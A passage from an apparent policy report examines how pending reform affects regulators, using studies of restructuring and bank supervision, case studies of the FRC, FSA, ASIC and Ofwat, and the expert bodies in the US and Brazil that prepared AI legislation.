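The table understates the temptation to pick short cases. In the time one 24-month case takes, a team could instead run four six-month cases in a row, and on average it would finish about 2.6 of them before abolition. In normal times, the long case is worth choosing if it does as much good as four short ones. Under the threat of abolition, it has to do as much good as 5.4 short ones. A director who follows this arithmetic will avoid investigating the largest companies, because those investigations tend to take the longest.

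The constant 3% monthly risk is the least realistic part of the illustration. It implies a 31% chance of abolition within a year, which would be very high for a regulator that is only under review. At 1% a month, the 24-month case would finish 79% of the time even without a savings clause. Once a law sets the closing date, the timing is no longer uncertain. If the agency will close in 18 months, a new 24-month case won't finish before then, and its outcome depends on what happens to open cases at the handover.

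The 90% is also only an assumption. A savings clause can transfer the legal right to continue a case, but not the investigators who understand the documents, and a successor with different priorities can quietly drop the case. The old regulator's staff also have to know about the clause when they choose cases. A clause added in the last week of debate may save open cases, but by then staff will already have been deterred from opening others.

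### What repeated restructuring does to employees

None of the empirical studies below isolates what a regulator does while reform is pending. To do that, a study would have to compare a regulator's cases, decisions and staff departures between the announcement and the handover with those of a regulator that was not waiting for reform. Most researchers have instead studied organisations after a reform, or the companies that a regulator supervises.

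A group at the University of Antwerp has done much of the statistical work on public bodies that governments reorganise again and again. In *More reforms, less innovation?*, Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen (2017) found that a series of imposed reforms weakens a culture of innovation. In a later study they measured absence from work, because stress, anxiety and a feeling of lost control all cause it. Employers record absence, so the measure doesn't depend on how employees answer a survey.

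*Repetitive reform*, by Wynen, Verhoest and colleagues, followed 34 public organisations in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, from 2012 to 2016. It found that staff absence rose significantly when an organisation went through far-reaching reforms in quick succession. The researchers explain this with threat-rigidity theory, which holds that managers who feel threatened take more decisions themselves and impose more formal procedures, while their employees avoid risks. In a regulator, that could mean more signatures before anyone opens an investigation, though the study measured absence, not casework.

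Another study, in *Legacies of the past* (Kleizen, 2020), comes closer to the anticipation model. It combined a database of structural reforms in Norway with a survey that asked civil servants in semi-autonomous agencies how much importance they gave to signals from politicians and parent ministries. Employees gave these signals more weight if their agency had been through more frequent and more recent reforms. Kleizen suggests that they watch their political superiors more closely because they want to foresee or prevent further upheaval.

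He is particularly concerned about supervisory agencies, which governments often make independent so that they treat companies impartially. Staff who watch ministers too closely might delay a sensitive investigation or soften a report. This fear is reasonable, but the survey was about attention, so it can't show whether anyone did either.

Using Flemish data, Kleizen, Verhoest and Wynen found in *Structural reform histories and perceptions of organizational autonomy* that intense restructuring reduced the freedom senior managers thought they had over strategy. The effect seemed to fade when an organisation went some time without another reform. Managers of bodies with their own legal personality did not report significantly more freedom than other managers, so formal independence may not do much to protect that freedom.

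The Flemish result is limited by its small sample, and the managers gave their views at only one point in time. Kleizen acknowledges that cause and effect could partly run the other way, because weak managers might both feel less free and be worse at fighting off reforms. A manager who feels constrained may also still make the same decisions.

All of these studies measure completed reform. An agency that has been through five reorganisations has good reason to expect a sixth, so anticipation may explain part of what the researchers found. But a count of past reforms can't separate the effect of fearing another reform from that of exhaustion. The University of Antwerp's *Repetitive reform* page lists the group's newer work, including a 2023 article on bullying and harassment after workplace change in the Australian civil service. The group says there that little is known about why repeated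 reform has these effects.

### The time and money that reorganisation takes

Some evidence on managers' time comes from British government departments. *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (White and Dunleavy, 2010) draws on interviews with senior civil servants who had taken part in mergers and demergers over the previous 30 years. In a related article, *Hasty changes to the machinery of government*, White and Dunleavy argue that prime ministers often reorganise to show that they are making an impact, and that the costs are substantial. They found only one new prime minister since 1950 who had left the departments as they were.

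Hallsworth, White and Halpern describe the Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills, which Gordon Brown created in 2007 and abolished two years later. Six months after it opened, its officials were privately warning the heads of other departments about the practical costs of setting up a new department. One senior figure advised against creating one at all.

The cost estimates are less reliable than they look. The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019) puts the direct cost of a new department at £15 million or more and the lost productivity at up to £34 million. According to the TaxPayers' Alliance's *What does civil service reorganisation mean for taxpayers?*, the £15 million seems to come from a cost model in the 2010 report. The campaign group has its own reasons to question government spending, but it is right to ask where a widely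 quoted figure came from.

The £34 million productivity loss is an estimate based on one large department's wage bill, not a measurement of lost work. It assumes that a fifth of the staff lose a fifth of their productivity for ten months, according to Civil Service World's *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*. That is equivalent to the whole department losing 4% of its output over the same period. The Institute calls the assumption conservative, and Dunton, a journalist at Civil Service World, notes that such changes can take much longer than ten months.

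The same method put the productivity loss from creating the Department for Work and Pensions at £24 million. Setting up the department cost another £9 million, and aligning the salaries of its two predecessors cost £140 million, about four-fifths of the £173 million total. Regulators that merge could face the same problem if one of them has been paying more to compete with industry for staff.

Departments often can't provide better numbers. The National Audit Office (2010) judged central government very poor at identifying the costs of reorganisation, partly because there was no standard way to prepare a business case for one. White and Dunleavy wanted a select committee to assess each change after 18 months to two years, with help from the auditors. Any dip in productivity should be evident by then, according to an LSE summary of their proposals.

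This evidence also comes from completed reforms, mostly in ministries. Lost time in a ministry delays its policies, but in a regulator it may leave a dangerous product on the market. The figures probably miss much of the time lost before a reform, when managers may spend a year planning for the new organisation, because the Institute's ten months describe staff adjusting to it afterwards.

### How companies respond to a change of regulator

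The best statistical evidence comes from banks, which publish detailed accounts and differ in who supervises them. In July 2010, the US Congress passed a law abolishing the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings institutions and had a reputation for leniency. Other federal bank regulators took over its work a year later.

Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, used this closure to study the effect of stricter supervision. They compared institutions that the OTS had supervised with other banks, before and after the change. The new supervisors were stricter, but the former OTS institutions increased their lending to small businesses by about 10%. Most of the increase came from institutions with plenty of capital. Granja and Leuz think that stricter supervisors made the institutions correct weaknesses in how they managed and granted loans.

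Their study measures how regulated companies behaved after their regulator had been abolished. It is useful evidence against the idea that closing a regulator must leave an industry less well supervised. It does not show what OTS examiners did during the year when they knew their agency was about to close.

European banks provide evidence from the period when a reform is pending. On 12 September 2012, the European Commission proposed that the European Central Bank (ECB) should supervise the eurozone's banks. That December, finance ministers agreed which banks the ECB would supervise directly. The main criteria were assets of more than €30 billion, or more than 20% of the home country's GDP. The ECB took over on 4 November 2014, so these banks had almost two years to prepare.

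Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2016), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, used data from 2011 to 2014 to compare 103 banks that expected to move to ECB supervision with 233 that expected to stay with their national supervisors. They measured how the gap between the two groups changed from early 2013, when the banks could tell which group they would be in.

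Annual loan growth at the banks due to come under ECB supervision was 4.6 to 5.0 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and their reserves for bad loans also grew more slowly. Their ratio of equity to assets rose by 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points, from a sample average of 9.75%. They had not raised more equity than the other banks, so the ratio rose because they held back lending. Some borrowers, probably the riskier ones, found credit harder to get before the ECB officially began supervising these banks.

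Fiordelisi and his colleagues then checked for other explanations. The gap between the groups did not widen in 2012, before the banks knew who would supervise them. The banks' other earning assets showed no similar effect, and large banks in European countries outside the euro did not cut lending in the same way. These checks make it much less likely that a general trend among large banks produced the result.

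Fiordelisi and colleagues conclude that the banks cut lending because they expected supervision to be permanently stricter under the ECB. The ECB had announced that it would review the banks' loans before taking over, and preparing for that review may explain some of the cuts, since banks that later did badly in the stress test cut their lending more than the rest. But the best-capitalised banks, which had little to fear from the test, cut theirs about as much as the average bank in the group.

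This is good evidence that pending reform changes how regulated companies behave. It is much weaker evidence about regulators, because the study did not observe what national supervisors were doing in those two years. A national supervisor might have pressured its largest banks so that the ECB would not find embarrassing problems in their accounts. The banks would then have cut lending partly because their old regulator had become tougher, but their balance sheets alone would look much the same with or without that pressure.

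The banks also expected a stricter regulator and knew the date. Companies that expect a weaker regulator, or none, have the opposite incentive, and they may be right to wait if the reform could still collapse. The European result therefore doesn't rule out delayed compliance in an industry where nobody knows which body, if any, will be in charge.

### How a study could isolate pending reform

A researcher would need monthly records from several regulators, beginning well before each announcement. The records would have to show how long officials expected each case to take when they opened it, how many cases they dropped, and how experienced the departing staff were. Total case numbers would not be enough, since a regulator can raise them by choosing easy cases.

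The hardest problem is that governments rarely pick regulators for review at random. A review often follows a scandal, which can make a regulator stricter or drive out its staff even without any threat of reform. The answer is to choose comparison cases that started out alike, as Sulitzeanu-Kenan's study of press coverage did. Here, those would be regulators that had failed just as publicly but were not reviewed.

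Abandoned reforms would be especially useful for studying the effects of pending reform. When a government announces a new regulator and then drops the idea, the existing one faces replacement for a time but never goes through a handover. If its investigators avoid long cases during that period, transition work after a handover can't be the reason. Britain's audit regulator has been in roughly this position since the Kingman review.

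The OTS would make another good test. US bank regulators publish their formal enforcement orders, so a researcher could compare the orders the OTS issued in its last year with those of regulators that Congress had left in place. The closing date was known, which removes one source of uncertainty but means the result might not apply to a regulator whose fate was still undecided.

Even a careful study would have few cases, since governments rarely replace regulators. Case histories can show which explanation officials gave at the time, and whether the regulator's casework slowed before or after staff began to leave. They are worse at showing what the regulator would have done if nobody had threatened it.

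## Four regulators under review or facing abolition

Britain's audit regulator waited seven years to be replaced before ministers decided not to create its successor. It published enforcement figures for most of that time, which can be used to test whether a regulator gets tougher while reform is pending. Three other regulators make useful comparisons. Britain's Financial Services Authority knew for almost three years that it would close. Australia's conduct regulator for financial companies faced a royal commission but was not abolished. Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales, learned in July 2025 that the government planned to abolish it.

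### The Kingman review and the regulator that ministers never built

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets British standards for audit and corporate governance, inspects the audits of large companies and disciplines auditors who do them badly. After the outsourcing company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, two select committees accused the FRC of timidity and of being too close to the firms it regulated. In April the business secretary asked Sir John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, to review it. BEIS's *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018) came out that December.

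Kingman called the FRC "a rather ramshackle house, cobbled together with all sorts of extensions over time". It had no proper basis in statute, and it relied partly on a levy that companies paid voluntarily. The government had told it to delegate as much as possible to industry bodies, so in effect a trade association regulated the largest audit firms. Between 2016 and 2018 it had 21 vacancies on its board and councils but advertised only one in the national press. It sometimes recruited through the alumni networks of the biggest audit firms.

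He proposed replacing it with an Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority (ARGA), with statutory powers and a compulsory levy. He also wanted a system for holding company directors to account even if they weren't accountants. He considered merging the FRC with the Financial Conduct Authority but thought that body already had too much to do. He decided against splitting up the FRC because its work on audits, company reports and governance fitted together.

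Kingman also published a list of improvements that the FRC and the government could make without waiting for a new law. These included advertising board posts, hiring more senior staff and working more closely with the Insolvency Service.

The wait went on much longer than he intended.

- March 2019: the government accepted the proposal for a new regulator.
- November 2023: ministers shelved the bill to focus on growth and competitiveness, according to City AM's *FRC chief urges audit reform before next corporate scandal*.
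- July 2024: a new Labour government revived it in its first King's Speech.
- July 2025: ministers postponed publishing a draft, blaming the amount of other legislation before Parliament, according to Linklaters' *ARGA delayed again*.
- January 2026: ministers dropped the plan.

According to Kennedys' *ARGA no more?*, the government still says it will put the FRC on a statutory footing when parliamentary time allows. In February 2026 the accountancy body ICAEW, which helps to regulate auditors, said in *Prepare for 2026* that it wasn't clear what that meant.

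### Did the FRC become tougher?

The table gives the FRC's main enforcement figures for the years with the most complete data. Fines are totals before discounts for settling early.

| Year to 31 March | Fines | Investigations opened | Investigations open at year end | Enforcement staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | £15.5m | – | – | about 28 |
| 2019 | £42.9m | 15 | 41 | 35 |
| 2021 | £16.5m | – | – | – |
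| 2022 | £46.5m | 15 | 47 | – |
| 2023 | £40.5m | 10 | 38 | – |
| 2024 | £48.2m | 6 | 35 | 70 |
| 2025 | £14.5m | 8 | 32 | 64 |
| 2026 | £18.2m | 7 | 25 | 61 |

The FRC announced in 2019 that fines had nearly tripled in the year of Kingman's review, and that non-financial sanctions, such as reprimands and orders to change audit procedures, had risen from 11 to 38. The law firm RPC's *48% rise in the value of fines issued to audit firms by* (2020) attributed a rise in fines to criticism of the FRC and of auditors. But RPC counted calendar years, and by that measure fines on audit firms rose only 48% between 2018 and 2019. Because so few cases make up the total, moving the start of the year by three months can change the result considerably.

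The FRC's *Annual Enforcement Review 2019* (2019) reports that fines on audit firms rose from £14.8 million to £40.6 million, and the number of these fines rose from four to nine. Most of the increase came from finishing more cases, since the average fine rose by only about 22%, from £3.7 million to £4.5 million. Audit investigations usually take years, so the FRC must have opened many of these cases before Kingman was asked to review it.

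Two earlier reforms also make the FRC's enforcement record harder to interpret. Since June 2016, the FRC had needed to prove only that an auditor had breached a relevant requirement, rather than misconduct as before. This change probably explains little of the jump in 2018/19, because the FRC finished its first case under the new procedure only that year, but it made later cases easier to win. New guidance on penalties also took effect in June 2018, following a separate review in which Sir Christopher Clarke, a former judge, recommended fines of £10 million or more for some serious failures.

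Kingman noticed that the FRC was already changing. Many people who gave him evidence said it had improved significantly since 2016, and he welcomed the extra staff and new leadership of the enforcement team, which had grown from six people to 35 in a decade. His review can't have caused improvements that he observed while carrying it out, although the FRC may have worked harder on them because it was under review.

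His report did have some direct effects. The FRC began publishing an annual enforcement review because he had recommended regular reporting, according to an FRC email reproduced in ShareSoc's *FRC Enforcement of its Rules*. The FRC's enforcement staff also grew by 23% in 2021/22 (FRC, 2022), which Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, linked to preparations for ARGA.

The FRC pursued long cases even though it might have been abolished before they ended. It opened an investigation into Carillion's accountants in March 2018 and imposed the last sanctions on 31 December 2025. The new regulator was meant to take over the FRC's work, so FRC investigators had little reason to fear that a handover would end the case. The FRC's leaders also had no reason to resist the reform, which offered them more power. In June 2026 the chair, Jan du Plessis, called the government's decision not to abolish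 the FRC a "missed opportunity", according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Should Have Replaced Audit Watchdog, Its Chairman Says* (2026).

The claim that the FRC became tougher without a statute is therefore largely true up to 2024. The FRC had more investigators, used a wider range of sanctions and told the public more about its work. The evidence that pending reform caused the change is much weaker.

### Are the FRC's gains eroding?

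In *The government is wrong to ditch plans for the Audit and Reporting*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government credits the FRC with addressing more than half of Kingman's 83 recommendations. But he argues that because the FRC still lacks several powers, pressure from companies and auditors could gradually undo its progress once politicians lose interest.

- It depends on voluntary contributions for nearly 40% of its income.
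- It can discipline company directors only if they belong to the accountancy profession.
- It can't regulate most companies that aren't listed on the stock market.
- It has no powers to promote competition between audit firms.

The Carillion case illustrates the second gap. The FRC sanctioned five senior accountants who had worked for the company, but it had no power to act against directors who weren't accountants. It also couldn't force the company to hand over documents in that investigation. The FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, has said that gaps like these leave him as "sheriff for only half of the country", according to Linklaters.

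Some figures fit Gill's warning. Fines in 2024/25 were £14.5 million, slightly less than in the year before Kingman's review, even without adjusting for inflation. After discounts, the total was £9.7 million, according to MLex's *Total penalties on UK auditors drop by over two-thirds in 2024/25* (2025). The FRC opened seven investigations in 2025/26, compared with an average of 11 over the last eight years, according to its *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026).

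Annual fines are a poor measure, though, because one case can dominate them. A single fine of £30 million made up most of the 2023/24 total. Without it, that year's total would have equalled the full 2025/26 total of £18.2 million. Removing the largest fine on a firm from every year gives a fairer comparison. This leaves £20.5 million in 2022/23, £18.2 million in 2023/24, £8.0 million in 2024/25 and £11.7 million in 2025/26, which is still a fall, but a much smaller one.

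The drop in new investigations is harder to explain away. Linklaters' *FRC Enforcement* (2025) describes 2024/25 as a year of consolidation in which the FRC took a more pragmatic approach, including by using constructive engagement, where a firm agrees to fix its methods and the FRC doesn't impose a sanction. But a shift to constructive engagement alone wouldn't account for the drop, because the number of cases the FRC settled that way also fell, from 31 in 2019/20 to 13 in 2023/24, 12 in 2024/25 and 11 in 2025/26.

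Fewer possible cases are reaching the FRC's enforcement team. Its case assessors opened 70 in 2022/23 and 40 in 2023/24, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard attributes the fall to fewer referrals from other FRC teams. The FRC's own audit inspectors prompted three new investigations in 2022/23, two in 2023/24 and none in the next two years under the main audit procedure.

One possible reason is that audits have improved. When Kingman reported, the FRC's latest inspections had rated 73% of the Big Four firms' audits of FTSE 350 companies as good or needing only limited improvements. The share was 75% a year later, according to the FRC's *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2019* (2019). Moriarty told City AM that quality at the largest firms had risen consistently since the review. But the FRC grades these audits itself, and it has an interest in showing that its supervision works. Independent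 inspectors would need to grade a sample of the same audits to settle the question.

The smaller team isn't good evidence of decline either. The FRC had fewer than one enforcement employee for each open investigation in March 2019 and about 2.4 in March 2026. In 2025/26 it took an average of 21 months to reach the main milestone in an investigation, usually a formal report or complaint, down from 28 the year before. The 2025/26 average covers only six cases, so the improvement may not last.

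In July 2026 the FRC introduced two faster procedures for firms that admit failures early. Exceptional cooperation under these procedures can reduce a firm's fine by up to 25%, compared with 15% under the FRC's earlier practice. This could give investigators more time for difficult cases, but it could also let a weak regulator accept small penalties while reporting that it met its targets. Tracking whether investigations into the largest firms become rarer or end in lighter sanctions would help check for this.

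The government's decision to drop ARGA can't have caused the decline, because most of the decline came before it. The 2025/26 figures cover only ten weeks after the decision. Gill's prediction is about what happens when politicians stop paying attention, so the enforcement reviews of 2027 and 2028 will be a much better test of it.

Ministers said they dropped the bill because they wanted to reduce burdens on business, reform had become less urgent, and Parliament had no time. The claim that reform was less urgent must have been particularly frustrating for the FRC, because its improvement without new powers had helped ministers argue that it didn't need them. Gill accepts that the FRC has improved but points out that better management can't fill gaps in the law.

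### The Financial Services Authority, 2010 to 2013

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised almost every financial company in Britain, including Northern Rock, which in 2007 suffered the first run on a major British bank in over a century. The FSA's own auditors later found serious failures in how it had supervised the bank. Lord Turner, the FSA's new chair, reviewed financial regulation in 2009 and didn't recommend abolishing the FSA, but the Conservative Party recommended it in a policy paper that July.

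On 16 June 2010, after the general election, the Conservative chancellor, George Osborne, announced that the government would abolish the FSA. No independent body had recommended the new structure. It resembled the one Wallis had designed for Australia, except that it moved prudential supervision to the central bank. Parliament passed the Financial Services Act in December 2012, and the new regulators took over on 1 April 2013.

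The FSA's fines rose steeply during the financial crisis and reached a record in its last full year.

| Calendar year | Total fines |
|---|---|
| 2007 | £5m |
| 2008 | £23m |
| 2009 | £35m |
| 2010 | £89m |
| 2011 | £66m |
| 2012 | £312m |

The FSA's fines were already rising before Osborne announced its abolition, because it had adopted a policy of "credible deterrence" after years of light-touch regulation. In March 2010 it introduced a new method of calculating penalties, which it expected to make many of them much larger. The biggest fine of 2010, £33 million for JP Morgan, came two weeks before the announcement. In 2011, the first full year after the announcement, total fines fell. This timing doesn't support the simple explanation that the FSA raised fines to save itself.

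Most of the record total in 2012 came from fines for manipulating Libor, an interest rate used in contracts around the world. Barclays paid £59.5 million and UBS £160 million. Without those two fines, the total would have been about £92 million, close to the 2010 total. American authorities were investigating the same banks, so the FSA would have been under pressure to act whether or not it was closing.

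The FSA also continued work that made it enemies. In August 2010, two months after Osborne's announcement, it published rules that made banks reconsider complaints about payment protection insurance, which they had sold to millions of customers, many of whom didn't need it or couldn't use it. The banks' trade association challenged the rules in court and lost in April 2011. The banks eventually paid tens of billions of pounds in compensation.

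The handover was easier than the word "abolition" suggests. The FSA changed its name to the Financial Conduct Authority and kept most of its staff, while its bank supervisors moved to the Bank of England. Enforcement staff could therefore expect their cases to continue under the same legal entity. The FSA had split its supervisors into two groups in April 2012, a year before the law required it. This gave them time to practise, but managers had to reorganise the agency while still supervising banks after a financial crisis.

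Several senior people left the FSA before it was abolished. Sally Dewar, who ran its work on risk, went to JP Morgan in 2011. Margaret Cole, who had led the tougher enforcement policy, went to the accountancy firm PwC in 2012. Hector Sants, the chief executive, had planned to leave in 2010 but stayed until June 2012 to manage the transition. Senior regulators often move to the industry, so they may have left for reasons other than the abolition.

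A regulator can impose large fines and still do routine supervision poorly, so counting the FSA's fines would not have revealed its failure over the Connaught Income Fund. An insider warned the FSA about the fund in 2011. It collapsed the following year and left many retail investors with losses. Raj Parker, a lawyer who later reviewed the case, found that the regulation of the companies involved had been neither appropriate nor effective. The FSA had missed problems long before anyone planned to abolish it, so the transition alone can't explain this failure.

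### ASIC and the Hayne royal commission

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) is the conduct regulator in the structure Wallis proposed. It had a reputation for negotiating with banks that broke the law instead of taking them to court. In December 2017, after years of scandals over bad advice and fees for services customers never received, the government appointed Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, to lead a royal commission on misconduct in the financial industry.

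In his interim report of September 2018, Hayne harshly criticised ASIC for rarely going to court and for negotiating penalties that meant little to a large bank. He also asked whether its remit was too wide, so ASIC had reason to think he might recommend taking away some of its work.

ASIC changed its policy the next month. Its staff would ask "why not litigate?" when they thought a company had probably broken the law and that action would be in the public interest. In his final report, in February 2019, Hayne left ASIC in place. He recommended that ASIC start by asking whether a court should decide the consequences of a breach, and that a new authority assess how well the regulators performed.

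Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a regulator changing its policy while under review. The change closely matched Hayne's criticism, and ASIC made it while it could still influence his conclusions. But ASIC was also responding to what his hearings had revealed. Witnesses had publicly admitted serious misconduct, and any regulator would have found it hard to settle those cases quietly, even if its own future had been safe.

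In March 2019 Parliament raised the maximum civil penalty for a company to A$525 million per breach, and the government promised ASIC more than A$400 million in extra funding over four years. Any later increase in court action could have come from the money, the new law or the policy.

Litigation also carried risks. In 2019 ASIC lost a case against Westpac over how the bank checked whether borrowers could afford their home loans, and it lost the appeal in 2020. ASIC had started the case before the royal commission was set up, but critics used the defeat to argue that it was too eager to sue. In 2020 ASIC won a penalty of A$57.5 million against National Australia Bank for charging fees for services it hadn't provided, one of the practices Hayne had examined.

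ASIC retreated from its "why not litigate?" stance in 2021. The pandemic had made economic recovery the government's priority, and in August the treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, told ASIC that he expected it to support that recovery. Joe Longo, who had become chair after an expenses controversy damaged the previous leadership, dropped the slogan. He said that ASIC would still go to court but would choose from all its powers.

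But ASIC kept bringing cases after the slogan disappeared. In November 2021 it filed six against Westpac on the same day, and the following April the court ordered the bank to pay A$113 million. Some of the misconduct first came to light during the royal commission, so these cases were partly left over from the tougher period. In September 2025 ANZ agreed to penalties of A$240 million, which suggests that ASIC could still bring large cases years after its retreat.

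ASIC survived Hayne's review, but politicians have kept asking whether it should exist in its present form. Within six years it faced another proposal to break it up, when a Senate committee that had examined its investigations recommended in July 2024 splitting it into two regulators, one for companies and one for financial conduct.

### Ofwat after the Independent Water Commission

Ofwat sets the prices that water companies can charge and can fine them for breaking their licences. By 2024, the public was angry about sewage in rivers, and there were fears that Thames Water, the largest company, would run out of money. That October the UK and Welsh governments appointed an Independent Water Commission under Sir Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. The UK government had ruled out nationalising the industry, so the commission concentrated on how to regulate private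 companies.

Cunliffe published his final report on 21 July 2025, with 88 recommendations. One was to replace Ofwat in England with a single regulator that would also take over drinking water inspection and the Environment Agency's water work. In Wales, Ofwat's economic work would go to a Welsh body. The same day, the environment secretary, Steve Reed, announced that he would abolish Ofwat.

Ofwat began its largest set of investigations in November 2021, when it started examining how companies ran their sewage works. By July 2024 it had opened cases against all 11 companies that treat wastewater in England and Wales. In August 2024, two months before Cunliffe's appointment, it proposed fining three of them a total of £168 million.

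The results came while the commission was working and just after it reported. Yorkshire Water agreed in March 2025 to a £40 million package, mostly for improvements. In May Ofwat fined Thames Water £122.7 million, including £18.2 million for breaking rules on dividends. Anglian Water agreed to a £62.8 million package three days after the abolition announcement. Ofwat had secured a larger package, worth £126 million, from Southern Water in 2019, when the regulator was not facing abolition.

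Collecting the money was harder. In August 2025 Ofwat agreed that Thames Water could pay about a fifth of its fine first and the rest later, because the company was trying to avoid collapse. Anyone judging Ofwat's toughness by the announced fine alone would miss this delay. The delay probably had more to do with Thames Water's debts than with Ofwat's future, since a regulator with a secure future would have faced the same choice.

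David Black, Ofwat's chief executive, announced his resignation about two weeks after Reed's statement and left at the end of August. An interim chief executive took over. Ofwat still had to supervise the water companies' five-year, £104 billion spending programme, and its staff also had to help design the body that would replace it.

The government set out its plans in a white paper in January 2026, but it needs an Act of Parliament to create the new regulator and abolish Ofwat. Ofwat keeps its legal duties until such an Act takes effect, so water companies have to deal with it while trying to predict what its successor will require. Ofwat is also in a worse position than the FRC was, because its reform began with a minister promising to abolish it, and people from other agencies will take over part of its work.

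### What the four cases have in common

| | FRC | FSA | ASIC | Ofwat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Carillion's collapse | Financial crisis | Misconduct by banks | Pollution and Thames Water's debts |
| Who proposed the reform | Independent reviewer | A political party | Royal commission | Independent commission |
| When enforcement began to toughen | From 2016, before the review | From about 2008, before the announcement | October 2018, during the commission | From 2021, before the commission |
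| Later weakening | Fewer new investigations from 2022/23 | None visible in fines by 2012 | Policy change in 2021 | Too early to judge |
| What happened to the regulator | Ministers dropped its replacement | Closed in 2013 | Survived | Abolition announced in 2025 |

All four regulators took tougher or more visible action around the time of the review or announcement, but in three of them the change had started earlier. Only ASIC clearly changed its policy while a review body was still deciding what to recommend, and it did so within weeks of reading that body's criticism. If a review does make a regulator tougher, it seems most likely to do so while the regulator can still influence the outcome.

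Leadership changes were also common. The FRC's chief executive announced his departure shortly before Kingman reported, and Ofwat's left soon after Cunliffe reported. New leaders often want to distinguish themselves from their predecessors, so a policy change that looks like a response to the threat of reform may instead be due to the new leader. None of the four regulators provides good evidence that investigators avoided long cases. But neither the FSA nor the FRC is a strong test of that idea, because both expected most of their enforcement staff to move to the successor.

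The biggest obstacle to a causal claim is that the same scandal usually leads to both the review and the tougher enforcement. The regulator might have changed just as much without a review. A scandal also gives the regulator more cases. Carillion's collapse led to Kingman's review, but it also gave the FRC a huge failed audit to investigate, and the resulting fines against KPMG raised the total for 2023/24. The Libor scandal did the same for the FSA. Total fines would have risen at both regulators even if officials had kept applying the same standards.

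The FRC's later record partly gets around this problem, because reform was still pending after the scandal had faded. The number of investigations the FRC opened fell from 15 in 2021/22 to six in 2023/24, although ministers did not drop the bill until January 2026. If the prospect of reform alone had kept the FRC tough, the number should have held steady until then. This suggests that the scandal and the political attention that followed it mattered more than the pending reform. The evidence is far from conclusive, since audits may have improved, and by late 2023 the FRC's staff had good reason to doubt that the reform would happen.

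## Expert bodies that have prepared AI regulation

Kingman, Hayne and Cunliffe each assessed an existing regulator. A body that prepares AI law often has none to assess. Most of the five bodies below concentrated on what companies or government should do about AI and left much of the choice of regulator to whoever drafted the law, even though recommending a regulator should be easier when fewer officials have jobs to protect.

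| Body | Who appointed it | Created or announced | Final report | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI | Leaders of congressional committees and two cabinet secretaries | August 2018 | March 2021 | 31 |
| Brazil's commission of jurists | President of the Senate | February 2022 | December 2022 | 10 |
| California's working group | Governor | September 2024 | June 2025 | 9 |
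| Sweden's AI Act inquiry | Government | Autumn 2024 | Autumn 2025 | About 12 |
| UK healthcare AI commission | The medicines regulator | September 2025 | September 2026 | 12 |

The American figure includes about seven months before the commission first met.

### A US commission that wrote its own legislative text

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the annual defence law of 2018. The leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, the defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Other members worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell computing services to the government.

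These members knew the technology, but they also had a stake in some of the commission's conclusions. For example, the commission recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That may have been good advice, but members whose companies were likely to benefit were poorly placed to persuade a sceptic of it.

The commission also worked largely in private until a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, sued it. A federal judge ruled in 2019 that freedom of information law applied to the commission, and in 2020 that it had to open its meetings to the public. A statute that creates a commission can avoid such disputes by specifying which transparency rules apply.

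The commission was unusually good at getting text to legislators on time. During 2020 it sent Congress recommendations every quarter instead of saving them for the final report. Some of them became law in the defence act of January 2021, two months before that report came out. The report was more than 750 pages long and included draft legislative language, as did the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's earlier proposals.

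Most of its proposals on structure concerned how the government should organise itself to compete in AI. It wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, chaired by the vice president, and a senior official in each national security agency in charge of the responsible use of AI. On oversight, it proposed a task force to look for gaps in the law on privacy and civil liberties, in effect leaving much of the question of who should oversee AI to another temporary body.

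Congress changed some of the structures the commission proposed. The commission wanted leaders from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to run a joint steering committee on new technology, but the 2021 act only allowed the defence secretary to set up a committee. The commission also made a detailed proposal for a new agency, the National Technology Foundation. In 2022 Congress instead wrote into law a technology directorate inside the existing National Science Foundation. Senators had proposed such a directorate before the commission reported, so it wasn't simply a weaker version of the commission's idea.

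When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue its work. The project could promote the commission's recommendations, but Schmidt, a wealthy technology investor, paid for it.

### Brazil's jurists and the authority they did not name

Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, passed a short AI bill in 2021 that consisted mostly of general principles. The Senate wanted something more substantial. In February 2022 its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed 18 jurists to write a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the group.

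The Brazilian Senate's commission of jurists heard more than 70 experts, and Senate staff surveyed AI regulation in more than 30 countries. In December 2022 the commission delivered a report of over 900 pages with a complete draft bill. The bill would ban some uses of AI, place heavier duties on high-risk systems and allow fines of up to 50 million reais per violation. Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in May 2023 as bill 2338.

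The draft described a regulator's powers in some detail. One central authority would issue rules, investigate and impose fines, and industry regulators would coordinate with it. But the jurists left it to the executive branch to designate that authority, probably because the constitution lets only the president propose a law that creates a federal agency. A Senate bill that set one up could have failed in court.

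Brazil's National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) argued in 2023 that it should oversee AI. The Senate largely agreed, and in December 2024 it passed an amended bill that made the ANPD the coordinator of a national system of AI regulation. Under this version, industry regulators would oversee AI in their own fields, and the ANPD would cover activities that had no regulator.

This moved the bill from a central authority towards a network of regulators. The change makes sense for an AI system that approves loans, because a bank supervisor understands lending. It works less well for a general-purpose model that people use in dozens of industries, since each regulator would see only part of what the model does and the ANPD would have to combine what they found.

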